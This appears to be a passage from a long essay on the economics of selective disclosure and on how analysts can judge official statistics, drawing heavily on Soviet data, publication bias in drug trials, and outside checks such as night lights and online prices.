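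Some publishers lose by disclosing anything. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give the example of a centrist incumbent who learns whether conditions favor a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. If the voter also knew, she would elect the favored challenger; otherwise, she would keep the incumbent. The incumbent therefore wants to hide the information whichever challenger it favors. The voter could force disclosure only by treating silence as strong evidence for one particular side, although the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases.

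Gieczewski and Titova argue that this outcome is implausible. Whatever the politician knows, he could announce that he always stays silent and that voters should infer nothing from it. They consider an equilibrium plausible if no "coalition" could gain from such an announcement. A coalition here is a group of possible versions of one publisher, each with different information, not several agencies acting together. The politician's silence passes this test. Similarly, an analyst should not treat silence as bad news from an official whose superiors would punish any disclosure.

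In another example, a publisher has one fact that can help it and a second that can only hurt it, whatever it turns out to be. Under the same test, publishers with good news on the first fact reveal it and stay silent on the second. A ministry might publish a favorable national total and withhold the regional breakdown for this reason. The missing breakdown would then not imply that any region was doing badly.

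### When readers are not sceptical

Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing behavior alone. Milgrom dismissed this as unnatural because a buyer who received a precise and relevant report would surely use it. But some readers of hostile governments' statistics behave almost like this buyer. If foreign analysts treat every figure as propaganda, the government has no reason to publish good figures for them, so its silence is no longer evidence that the figures are bad.

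Credulous readers also interfere with unraveling. Suppose that half of the readers always take silence to mean 3, while the other half are sceptical, and the ministry cares about the average estimate. It now hides both a 1 and a 2. The sceptics correctly put the hidden figure at 1.5 on average and the credulous readers still say 3, so the average estimate is 2.25, which is higher than the ministry would get by publishing a 2. Because the credulous readers make it worthwhile to hide a 2, the sceptics can no longer tell a 2 from a 1.

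### Choosing not to measure

A ministry can avoid having a bad figure by not collecting one, but this strategy is harder to maintain than it looks. Suppose readers believe a silent ministry has not measured anything, and so estimate 3. The ministry could measure in secret, publish a 4 or a 5, and otherwise stay silent and keep the estimate of 3. Readers' estimates would then average 3.6, so the ministry would benefit from measuring unless the burden of doing so outweighed the gain of 0.6.

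Readers can work this out too. If measurement is cheap, they will suspect that the ministry has measured, and unraveling will force it to publish every figure except a 1. Readers' average estimate then returns to 3, and the ministry has paid for the measuring. It would have been better off if it could credibly promise not to measure. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds the same result in a more general model, where the sender would like to commit to learning nothing but is too tempted to learn in secret if information is cheap. If evidence or its certification costs too much, the sender learns nothing in any equilibrium.

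A legal duty to disclose can make the promise credible. If the ministry must publish whatever it measures, readers can take silence to mean that it has not measured, and estimate 3. Measuring would also yield 3 on average, but at the risk of a 1, so a ministry that dislikes risk or expense will not measure. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. This incentive comes from a duty to publish existing results, and a duty to measure would not create it.

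Less testing can be socially desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from mere foreknowledge. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire more information than is socially worthwhile, and requiring sellers to disclose it is desirable. Buyers may need the right to stay silent to have enough reason to acquire useful information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies the conclusion about sellers, since mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if owners already know more than buyers before investigating.

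Official statistics are often useful in Shavell's sense. A health ministry that stops counting infant deaths loses information that could help it prevent them, so a disclosure rule that discourages counting can do harm. This usefulness also limits how much measurement governments can avoid, as it did with Soviet production reports. Governments are probably most tempted not to measure what they do not need for their own work and what mainly helps outsiders judge them, such as public opinion about the government.

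Grossman warned of another problem with broad disclosure duties. Sellers who fear lawsuits over omitted facts may release so much material, much of it irrelevant, that buyers struggle to find what matters.

A publisher that does measure can still choose what kind of test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who picks a test in secret. Any test may fail to produce a result, so the seller can conceal a bad result by claiming to have none. Suppose buyers expect test A, but silence would look worse if they knew the seller had taken test B. The seller could secretly take test B, publish good results and withhold bad ones, and buyers would view the silence more favorably because they would assume it followed test A. Buyers can therefore be right about the test only if they expect the one for which silence looks worst.

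Sellers who can hide test results tend to prefer simple pass/fail tests. How buyers interpret silence depends only on the results the seller hides, so the seller gains nothing from measuring the good results more finely. If simple tests are cheaper or more likely to produce a result, the seller will choose them, and DeMarzo and colleagues show that the pass mark will be lower than the most informative one. A ministry that announces only that it has met a target may be doing something similar, especially if it also set the target.

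### Delayed figures

In all of these examples the ministry either publishes or stays silent forever, but in practice it can wait. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) considers a sender who at some point receives a single piece of evidence about conditions that switch at random between good and bad. The sender can release the evidence at any later time and wants readers to believe that conditions are good now.

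If the evidence carries a reliable date, the sender releases good news at once, because waiting gains nothing. The sender delays bad news until it is old enough not to lower readers' current estimate. Suppose good and bad periods each last four years on average, so conditions are good half the time in the long run. A reader who learns that conditions were bad two years ago should put the chance that they are good now at 32 percent. If the bad news is five years old, the chance is 46 percent, close to the long-run average of 50 percent. Releasing bad news also ends readers' suspicion that the sender is hiding something, so the sender does not have to wait until the news is completely out of date.

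The delayed Soviet livestock figures of the early 1930s fit this pattern reasonably well. Under this pattern, recent gaps are more worrying than old ones, and a publisher's release of bad figures from years ago is weak evidence that it is candid about the present.

When evidence is undated, a patient sender may hold back good news, because readers who see it later will think it is recent. Kolb and Zhou construct a case in which the sender at first releases nothing, then releases old good news at random times, and finally publishes new good news as soon as it arrives. An impatient sender releases good news immediately and bad news in occasional bursts, possibly after very long delays. Requiring evidence to be dated therefore helps readers interpret it and speeds up the release of good news. Most official statistics are labeled with the year they describe, so the case of dated evidence is usually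 the better guide, but officials sometimes quote figures in speeches without saying how old they are.

People may withhold the date of their data because the data are old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) models people who can pay to prove how recent their data are. Those with fresh data pay, while those with old data stay silent. The older the data already are, the less difference another year makes, so there is always some age at which proof is not worth its price. This gives analysts reason to suspect that an undated figure is old.

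### How far a state resembles a seller

Grossman's seller can guarantee his claims, so a buyer whose diamond weighs less than promised can return it. Readers of official statistics have no such remedy, and a government that withholds some figures can also falsify others. Grossman reasons that buyers would treat any claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. By that standard, a favorable figure that nobody outside the government can check is no better than silence. That standard is too harsh for figures that outsiders can test against other series, as Nutter and colleagues did with Soviet iron and steel.

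When buyers cannot check quality directly, Grossman's seller can guarantee a result they can observe, for example, that a car will not break down. Governments rarely offer anything comparable. Argentina's inflation-linked bonds resembled such a guarantee, but they gave investors little protection against a false inflation index because the government calculated the index itself.

States may also care less than sellers about what readers think. A seller's income depends on the buyer's estimate, while a ministry may gain very little from a foreign economist's good opinion. In the earlier example with a publication cost of 0.1, a ministry that cares only a fifth as much about readers' estimates behaves as if the cost were 0.5. It publishes nothing, however good its figures are, so its silence is no evidence about them. The official who decides may care even less, particularly if he would be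 punished for releasing an embarrassing figure and get no credit for a good one. Silence is therefore most informative when the publisher clearly wants something from its readers, such as loans or votes.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a state can commit itself to silence. Unraveling occurs because a ministry with a good figure wants to publish it. Grossman assumed a single sale with no later dealings between buyer and seller, so the seller has no reason to withhold good news. A state, however, expects to go on producing figures for decades. If it permanently classifies a series and withholds it even in good years, readers learn nothing from the gap in a bad year. This does not lower readers' estimates on average, because the concealed good years balance the bad ones. The Soviet censors' index of forbidden information could work in this way, as long as officials did not make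 exceptions when the news was good. They sometimes did make exceptions, as in the regional handbooks that printed mortality by age only where the situation was favorable.

Even when officials close a long-running series permanently, they usually know the latest figures when they decide. The first gap is therefore good evidence that conditions were bad at the time, unless something else explains it, such as an office reorganization or a new military secrecy rule. Later gaps are weaker evidence. Continued silence is still slightly bad news, because a strong recovery might have tempted officials to reopen the series, but they may also leave it closed out of habit or to avoid questions about the missing years.

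## What can be learned when a publisher picks a few figures out of many?

So far, we have assumed that the ministry has a single figure and must either publish it or stay silent. A ministry with many figures can publish only the best few, and readers may not notice that anything is missing.

Suppose a ministry runs several surveys of the same harvest. Each result equals the truth plus an independent error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The ministry publishes only the highest result. That result is a true record of what one survey found, but on average it is too high:

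| Surveys run | Average overstatement by the highest result | Standard deviation of the highest result | Standard deviation of the average of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

A reader who knows that the ministry ran five surveys can subtract 1.16 from the published figure to get an estimate that is right on average. She needs to know the number of surveys because the correction depends on it. If the published figure is 12, the estimate is about 10.8 for five surveys and about 10.0 for 25.

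A rough count of the surveys is often good enough, because the bias grows more and more slowly as their number rises. Going from one survey to five adds 1.16 to the bias, while going from 25 to 100 adds only about 0.54. Assuming no selection is the more serious mistake. The reader also needs to know how large the errors are and how far the surveys share them. If all the surveys rely on the same outdated map of farmland, the ministry's choice among them does not affect the error that comes from the map. When shared errors make up three-quarters of the variance, the selection bias is half what it would be if the errors were independent, but the shared error remains.

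The same arithmetic applies when a ministry publishes figures for its best provinces, as Soviet handbooks did with mortality by age. Differences between provinces then take the place of survey errors. Each figure may be exactly right, and the reader goes wrong only by treating it as typical.

### Showing successes and hiding failures

In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report only his most favorable observations. The sceptical buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen.

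For example, suppose a ministry has three figures, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and room to publish one. A reader who sees a 4 and thinks the ministry picked it at random estimates the average of all three at 3.33. If she knows it is the highest, the right estimate is 2.86, which is lower than the 3 she expected before the announcement. (With room for all three, unraveling could force the other two out.)

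Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, studied a publisher that reveals its successes and hides its failures. Observers know how many projects it has, but the publisher has learned only some of the outcomes, so a project it does not mention may have failed or may still be undecided. Suppose a ministry has started ten factories, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and has a 50 percent chance of already knowing each outcome. It announces three successes. Before the announcement, each factory had a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of being a success the ministry had not yet learned about, and a 0.4 chance of failing. Either would leave the factory unmentioned, so each of the seven unmentioned factories has a 0.3/0.7 = 43 percent chance of success.

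The reader should expect 3 + 7 × 0.43 = 6 successes in total, the same as before the announcement. One announced success would have lowered her estimate to 4.9, and five would have raised it to 7.1. If she still gave each unmentioned factory a 60 percent chance of success, she would expect 7.2 successes after hearing of three. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models this kind of reader, who weighs the displayed figures carefully but infers nothing from the omitted ones.

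All of this depends on readers knowing that there were ten factories. If they don't know the total, a publisher can release some of the failures and still mislead them. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to claim that conditions are better than they are, then release a large body of true data that looks like what those better conditions would produce. Suppose a ministry has good reports from 60 districts and bad reports from 40. It could publish all 60 good reports and 15 of the bad ones, making it look as if 80 percent of districts do well. Publishing some bad figures is therefore weak evidence of candor if nobody outside knows how many districts reported.

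### When selection helps the reader

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies how much choice to give a publisher that cannot disclose everything. A small example shows why the best amount can lie between no choice and complete freedom.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Each economic indicator is favorable 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 20 percent of the time in bad ones. The ministry must publish one indicator from an approved list, and it publishes a favorable one if it can. The reader concludes that conditions are good if the indicator is favorable and bad if it is not. With one indicator on the list, she is right 70 percent of the time. With two, she is right 74 percent of the time, because conditions are probably bad if neither indicator is favorable. With ten, she is right only 55 percent of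 the time, because the ministry can nearly always find a favorable one.

If indicators are often favorable even in bad times, giving the publisher any choice of which to release makes the reader less accurate. For example, if each indicator has a 90 percent chance of being favorable in good times and a 50 percent chance in bad times, instead of 60 and 20, letting the publisher choose between two indicators lowers the reader's accuracy from 70 percent to 62 percent.

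*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that whether selection helps a reader depends on how thin the upper tail of the measurement errors is. The paper compares a reader who sees one random measurement with a reader who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. With normal errors, the second reader makes better decisions, because she can correct for the bias and the highest results vary less than single random ones, as the third column of the table shows. With exponential errors, which produce very large overstatements more often, selection makes her decisions worse. The standard deviation of the highest of five measurements is then 1.21 times that of a single one.

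This is only a limited defense of cherry-picking. Di Tillio and colleagues compare selected figures with the same number of random ones. A reader who saw all five surveys would do better still, because their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the highest figure. The result also depends on how the publisher selects. If it releases a measurement only when that measurement exceeds a fixed cutoff, selection harms the reader even with normal errors. A ministry that announces only the results that beat its targets is closer to that case.

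### Further tests in private

Readers often don't know how many measurements there were because the publisher can always take another one in private. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a publisher that announces one test in advance and discloses its result. The publisher may then secretly run more tests and disclose only the results it likes.

Suppose foreign lenders lend a government nothing if they think the chance of a healthy economy is below one-third, $2 billion if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and $3 billion if it is higher. After the announced test, they put the chance at one-half, so they offer $2 billion. The government could now run a private test that reveals whether the economy is healthy, and publish the result only if it is. If the lenders did not suspect a private test, the government would gain $1 billion when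 the economy is healthy and lose nothing when it is not.

Lenders who suspect a government of running extra tests and hiding the results will think worse of it if it publishes nothing further. The government can then end up worse off than if it could have promised not to run more tests. Dai and colleagues find that this happens only when lenders are unsure how many extra tests the government can run. If they know the limit is three, the government can run three uninformative tests and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If they are almost certain of the limit, there is an equilibrium in which the government loses almost nothing.

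The publisher suffers here, and readers may even gain. If the number of possible tests has no upper bound, in one equilibrium the government reveals the whole truth in the announced test, because sceptical lenders would accept nothing less. But this again assumes sceptical readers, and a publisher with credulous readers has good reason to keep testing.

### What a register adds

Medicine has unusually good evidence on selective release because a regulator keeps a record of what companies measured. American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance and must later report the results those methods produce, including the raw data.

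In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared this record with the medical journals. They searched for a published article on each of 74 trials, which tested 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
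|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found that 94 percent of the trials were positive, when the true share was 51 percent. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were negative or questionable. Because companies and journals almost always published the good results, a reader who knew that a trial existed but could not find it in print could be nearly certain that it had not succeeded.

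The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations of patients' scores. It was 0.31 across all the registered trials and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32 percent. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and favorable reporting within the published ones for the other 0.04. Nine of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA left out the result the trial was designed to measure, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

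Turner and colleagues could infer from the register which kinds of results were published, but not why. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or editors had rejected them.

Readers would have struggled to detect any of this from the journals. A common check is to plot each trial's result against its size. If small trials get published only when they find large effects, the published small trials will look more favorable than the large ones. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows these plots for the same 12 drugs, and none of the plots appears to show this pattern on visual inspection.

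Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) updated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47 percent of the trials without positive results, up from 11 percent for the older drugs, and the inflation of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, leading journals had made advance registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 American law had required public registration of many trials. Turner and colleagues credit these rules with a major role, but say that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement of the law has been lax, and over $5 billion in accrued fines has gone uncollected.

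For official statistics, a comparable register would have to list each series and its method before anyone knew the results. The Soviet centre's reports on more than 10,000 commodities give outsiders a count, which is much less useful because it does not identify the missing series or prevent officials from changing a definition after seeing the figures.

### Estimating the release rule from published results

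Researchers without a register can sometimes work out the release rule from the published results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives two ways to do this for scientific studies. Journals tend to prefer "statistically significant" results, which usually means estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

One method uses replications. Suppose researchers repeat every published study in the same way and on the same scale. Without selection, a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 50 cases of the first kind and five of the second, significant results must be ten times as likely to get published as insignificant ones.

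The second method compares studies of differing precision. If true effects are unrelated to precision, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise added. When publication is selective, insignificant results are missing from that pattern.

Both methods give only relative probabilities of publication. A journal that publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others produces the same pattern as one that publishes half of the significant results and a twentieth of the others, so the number of missing studies remains unknown. But relative probabilities are enough to correct a published estimate. If significant results are ten times as likely to appear, the correction reduces a published estimate of 2.2 standard errors to about 1.1. With a true effect of that size, half of published estimates would be above 2.2 and half below. An estimate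 of 4 standard errors barely changes.

Andrews and Kasy applied the replication method to experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The second method gave similar answers. In research on minimum wages, significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant findings.

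These corrections depend on assumptions that official data rarely satisfy. The errors must have a known distribution, usually normal. The first method requires replications that are published regardless of their results. The second requires many comparable studies. Their precision must be unrelated to the true effect, and publication must depend only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. A government usually publishes one infant mortality rate a year, without a standard error, and nobody else can repeat the count. The approach is more promising where many regions or agencies report similar figures.

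The basic model also assumes that researchers do not make small adjustments to push an estimate over the significance threshold, though it allows them to discard one analysis and run another. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, find that rerunning analyses until a result is significant always worsens the bias. Small adjustments can reduce it when journals publish few insignificant results, because near misses are then published at values just above the threshold, which lowers the published average. The two practices together may have reduced the bias by as much as 54 percent in research on behavioral nudges, but they increased it by 27 percent in research on development aid.

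Officials can do something similar by choosing among methods of calculation. The Soviet life expectancy figure that only just rounded up to 70 looks very much like a near miss that someone adjusted. One such figure could be a coincidence, but many official figures just above their targets give an analyst good reason to suspect adjustment.

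## Can the figures that are published be trusted?

The reasoning in the last three sections assumes that the publisher can withhold figures but not falsify them. If it can also falsify them, much of that reasoning fails. A ministry that can freely publish a good harvest figure in a bad year has little need to withhold anything, so the gaps in its data reveal little.

Western economists faced the question of whether to trust official figures as soon as they began to study the Soviet economy. The most influential answer came from Abram Bergson, who ran the Russian division of the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, and later recalculated Soviet national income using Western definitions. In a 1953 article, which Rosefielde (2003) quotes in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, Bergson argued that Soviet officials withheld some figures and calculated many of the rest badly,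 but generally did not practice "free invention" or keep double books.

Bergson cared about this distinction between faulty methods and free invention because an analyst can often repair a badly calculated figure, which still contains what he called "a core of fact". Free invention would rule out research altogether. In another passage, which the economic historian Mark Harrison quotes in *Providing for Defense*, Bergson described the withholding of information as "something of a testimonial to the reliability" of what the Soviet government did publish. A government willing to invent figures could have filled its newspapers with impressive output statistics, but the Soviet government printed almost none during the long blackout.

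This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A government would keep its arms production secret whether or not its statisticians were honest, and it can withhold some figures while inventing others.

Bergson accepted that Soviet factories and farms falsified their own reports, and he noted that almost all the known defects in the figures made the economy look better. If the leadership did not introduce these defects deliberately, he wrote, it was at least "notably tolerant" of them. He offered the rather vague assurance that many of his reasons for doubting that the central authorities invented figures also put some upper limit on local falsification.

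### The captured plan

The main test of Bergson's view was the secret plan for 1941 that the German army captured. Soviet officials had marked it "not for publication", so they presumably wrote it for their own use. If the state had kept one set of figures for its planners and another for the world, the figures in the plan should have differed from the published ones. Allen reports that the two were identical, apart from minor discrepancies that analysts could explain.

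Accounts differ on what the analysts compared. Allen mentions published statistics in general, particularly those given at the Eighteenth Party Congress. Nutter and colleagues describe a narrower comparison, between the plan's targets and those the government announced in 1941. By their account, the government gave the public the same goals it gave its planners, which is not direct evidence that it reported past output truthfully.

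The plan does allow an indirect check on output. Its targets were generally well above the published output for 1940, by 21 percent for pig iron, 15 percent for coal and 11 percent for crude oil. If true pig iron output in 1940 had been a fifth below the published 14.9 million tons, the secret target of 18 million would have required a rise of about 51 percent in one year. Nutter and colleagues already considered the plan ambitious, so an exaggeration that large is unlikely, though this check would not detect one of 5 percent.

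The test has other limits. It covers one year and one document, which left out munitions, and it can't show whether figures on subjects such as famine deaths are reliable. A secret document can also repeat a public lie if its readers are not senior enough to know the truth.

After the Soviet archives opened, the historian R. W. Davies found that the government had falsified its published military budgets from 1931 to 1933 to influence disarmament talks in Geneva. It continued the deception in 1934 and 1935 to smooth the return to roughly truthful accounts in 1936. Actual defense spending rose from 3.0 percent of the country's labor incomes in 1931 to 5.3 percent in 1932. According to Harrison, only the Politburo, the party's top committee, saw the true accounts. Most officials saw the same false ones as the public, so a budget document stolen from one of them would have matched the published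 figures.

Even so, the archives on balance support Bergson. The published figures for weapons procurement in the 1930s differ only slightly from the archival ones. The archives also refute a later conjecture that industrial managers had greatly inflated wartime arms output. Harrison calls the false budgets exceptional, judging by the documents released so far, but they were not unique. Stalin also announced a population figure well above his statisticians' estimate. In both cases the government lied about a single prominent, politically important total that outsiders could not easily check.

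### Why planners needed true figures

The Soviet state had a practical reason to keep accurate figures for its own use. It ran the economy by allocating materials, and as late as 1959 it distributed 700 to 800 commodities centrally. If planners counted a million tons of steel that did not exist, they would assign it to factories that would never receive it.

Falsifying the published totals while keeping true ones for the planners would have been laborious, because the false figures for ore, coke, pig iron and steel would have had to agree with one another every year. Inventing a single total for the defense budget was much easier, which may be why the known fabrications are single totals of that kind.

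But planners who want true figures do not necessarily get them. In *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, the Soviet specialist Gregory Grossman (1960) writes that officials used the same reports to plan production and to reward or punish the people who made them. Managers therefore helped to produce the numbers by which their superiors judged them, which he considers perhaps the greatest defect of the statistical system. Nutter and colleagues mention a clerk who weighed coal and was paid according to how much he recorded. Farms reported so many animals dying of natural causes that a 1951 decree required a veterinarian to confirm each death.

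Allen thought that local padding distorted the national figures very little. Each factory had a party secretary, a secret police officer and a chief accountant who answered to the state, and state banks audited its transactions. A director could "borrow" one percent of next month's output to meet this month's target, but he had to subtract it later. American experts who visited plants with 40 percent of Soviet steel capacity in 1958 and 1959 reported no falsification, although they doubted some of the data they received.

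Nutter and colleagues were less confident in the controls. The officials who were supposed to watch the director often shared the rewards when the factory met its plan, and customers in an economy of shortages rarely complained about short deliveries.

In 1935 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, complained on the army's behalf that heavy industry was delivering fewer weapons than it claimed. An investigation found that his own staff had miscounted nearly everything. Industry had overstated its deliveries only for aircraft, by including planes that went to a civil defense organization and some left over from the previous year's orders. Harrison takes this as evidence that the Soviet system could count accurately where numbers mattered, given enough effort. Households buying shoes had no such power to challenge producers, and Nutter and colleagues expected the worst exaggeration in consumer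 goods.

If factories exaggerate output by 10 percent every year, the published level is wrong but the growth rate is right. Nutter and colleagues doubted that exaggeration had kept increasing after the early Soviet years. They concluded that it inflated growth measured from 1913 or 1928, but not necessarily growth measured from later years.

### True figures that mislead

Even a disclosed change of definition can mislead substantially. The grain figures for 1933 to 1954 counted the crop in the field. If a fifth of the standing crop never reaches the barn, a country that stores 80 million tons every year would report 80 million before the switch to field counts and 100 million after it, an apparent increase of 25 percent.

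A careful reader could limit comparisons to years reported on the same basis, or subtract an estimate of the losses. The second method is not fully reliable, because rain at harvest time can ruin grain already included in the field count. American intelligence officers also checked the figures independently by estimating harvests from the weather and past yields, the same technique Soviet inspectors used to test reports from the farms.

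Allen calls the switch one of the best examples of Soviet manipulation for propaganda, and it probably was. But someone who knew the definition could still learn a good deal from the figures, which would have been impossible if they had been invented.

Hidden inflation is a harder problem because it was not disclosed in a footnote. To measure growth, statisticians value each year's output at fixed prices, but a new product has no old price. Suppose a factory replaces a lathe priced at 1,000 rubles with a slightly better one priced at 1,500. If it makes the same number of lathes, its recorded output rises by 50 percent. Every price and quantity in the calculation may be accurate, yet most of the growth is illusory. Harrison's *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* quotes Nutter, who compared measuring such change to asking how much a caterpillar grows when it turns into a butterfly.

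The effect on Soviet totals was large. Official figures showed national income growing 16.7 percent a year from 1928 to 1937, while Bergson's recalculation gave 11.9 percent. Over nine years, income would rise to 4.0 times its starting level at the official rate and about 2.75 times at Bergson's. Bergson attributed the gap mainly to the pricing of new goods, but another economist, Stanley Cohn, redid the calculation from different data and found that this did not explain the whole gap.

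The problem continued after the war. *Postwar Russian Economic Growth* (Harrison 2003) compares official series with those of the CIA, which adopted Bergson's methods. The difference suggests hidden inflation of 5.6 percent a year in machine building between 1951 and 1987, compared with 1.1 percent in light industry and 0.7 percent in food. Hidden inflation of 5.6 percent a year would exaggerate machinery output about sevenfold over the whole period.

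### Bergson's critics

The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin was one of the first critics of the official statistics to be heard publicly inside the country. His estimates of growth were far below the government's. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) finds that Khanin's estimates and the CIA's give the same average growth rate for 1950 to 1987 but differ on the timing of growth. For the early 1980s, the official growth rate was about 3.5 percent a year, the CIA's was below 2 percent, and Khanin's was below 1 percent, which would mean that output per person had almost stopped growing.

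Khanin's results count against the official totals but give some support to Bergson's approach, because Khanin, a hostile critic, made his own calculations and arrived at nearly the same long-run growth as the Americans who had worked from Soviet data. Harrison also warns that, as the Soviet Union declined, many people believed low estimates simply because they were low.

Rosefielde calls Bergson's defense of Soviet data more of a hunch than a proof, and says that Bergson never had a reliable way to decide when to stop giving a figure the benefit of the doubt. The CIA replaced series that it suspected of hidden inflation with counts of physical goods, which could have made its estimates too high or too low. Important conclusions depended on these replacements. On the CIA's figures, the productivity of Soviet labor and capital fell during most of the period after 1960. With the official series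 for industry in place of the CIA's, productivity rises by 0.8 percent a year between 1965 and 1985.

Rosefielde's strongest point seems to be that Western economists could not both call Soviet data reliable and reject the official totals without saying which data they trusted and why. Bergson's thesis holds up best for physical quantities that planners used, such as tons of steel, and worst for totals in rubles.

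Rosefielde's other argument is weaker. He thinks the sudden collapse of the Soviet Union casts doubt on statistics that showed a viable economy. Harrison replies that the corrected statistics never showed a successful economy. According to the CIA, Soviet output per person grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1980, compared with 3.1 percent in Western Europe. Greece and Spain, which had started at a similar income, grew by about 5 percent a year, and Japan by 6 percent. Anyone who believed the CIA's figures would have seen a mediocre economy that was missing its chance to catch up.

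Near the end of the Soviet period, some Western experts concluded that the statisticians had begun to lie outright. The Los Angeles Times, in *Cooking the Soviet Books* (1987), gives examples:

| Growth reported for | Official figure | Western recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trade, 1985 | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Retail trade, 1986 | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| National income, 1985 and 1986 | over 3% a year | 0.8% a year |

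The experts found the discrepancies by checking the official estimates against other data. Several of them suspected that officials were deceiving the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because figures showing progress would weaken his case for reform. This motive is conjecture, but if they were right, the argument that planners need true figures has a serious flaw, because the officials who compile the figures may not want the policy that true figures would support.

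Official series can contradict each other because the government has lied or because it has left something out. The next section discusses an example of omission, the mismatch in Soviet labor statistics that *Closing the “Bergson Gap”* (Davies, 2001) examines.

### Tests from outside the statistical office

Bergson had to check Soviet statistics mostly against other Soviet statistics. Economists now have proxies that a statistical office does not control, such as satellite images and shop prices.

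In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared the economic growth that 184 countries reported with satellite records of the growth in their lights at night from 1992 to 2013. Richer places usually use more light. If every government reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported output in a dictatorship as in a democracy. Martínez found that reported output rose more for the same increase in light in less free countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that upper figure, a country that grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

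Martínez tested many explanations other than falsification for why light and output might be related differently in autocracies, such as a different mix of industries, and none removed the pattern. He also found that the pattern was stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, as we would expect if they were falsifying figures. But the result is an average over many countries, so it cannot show that a particular government falsified its figures for a particular year. It also does not distinguish falsification by top officials from exaggeration by their subordinates.

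A test of one country's figures is more convincing if the same method gives the right answer elsewhere. Alberto Cavallo tested Argentina's disputed inflation rate this way in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). He collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011, and built a price index for each country. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his index roughly followed the official one. In Argentina, it showed inflation of about 20 percent a year, while the official rate was about 8 percent.

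One supermarket does not represent all consumer spending, so small differences would mean little. But if online prices were a bad guide to inflation, the other four indices should have failed too. Venezuela's result also shows why an analyst should test each series instead of judging a government by its reputation.

The evidence on China is less clear. In *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016), Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu checked the official figures using the fact that households spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities such as grain as they get richer. Surveys of rich and poor households in the same year show how the share falls with income. If official figures show real incomes rising by 10 percent, but the share spent on necessities falls only as much as expected from a 5 percent rise, official inflation was probably too low and official growth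 too high. They concluded that the official figures were a smoothed version of reality, which overstated consumption growth in the 2000s and understated it in the 1990s.

Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reached a more favorable conclusion in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017). They used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators, then predicted growth from the combination. Their estimates were consistent with growth above the official rate and did not support claims that the economy had slumped in late 2015.

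These two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because one measures household consumption and the other total output, and they concentrate on different years. A government that smooths its figures will understate growth in some years and overstate it in others. Together, the papers are better evidence against a constant exaggeration of growth than for the accuracy of the official figure in any single year.

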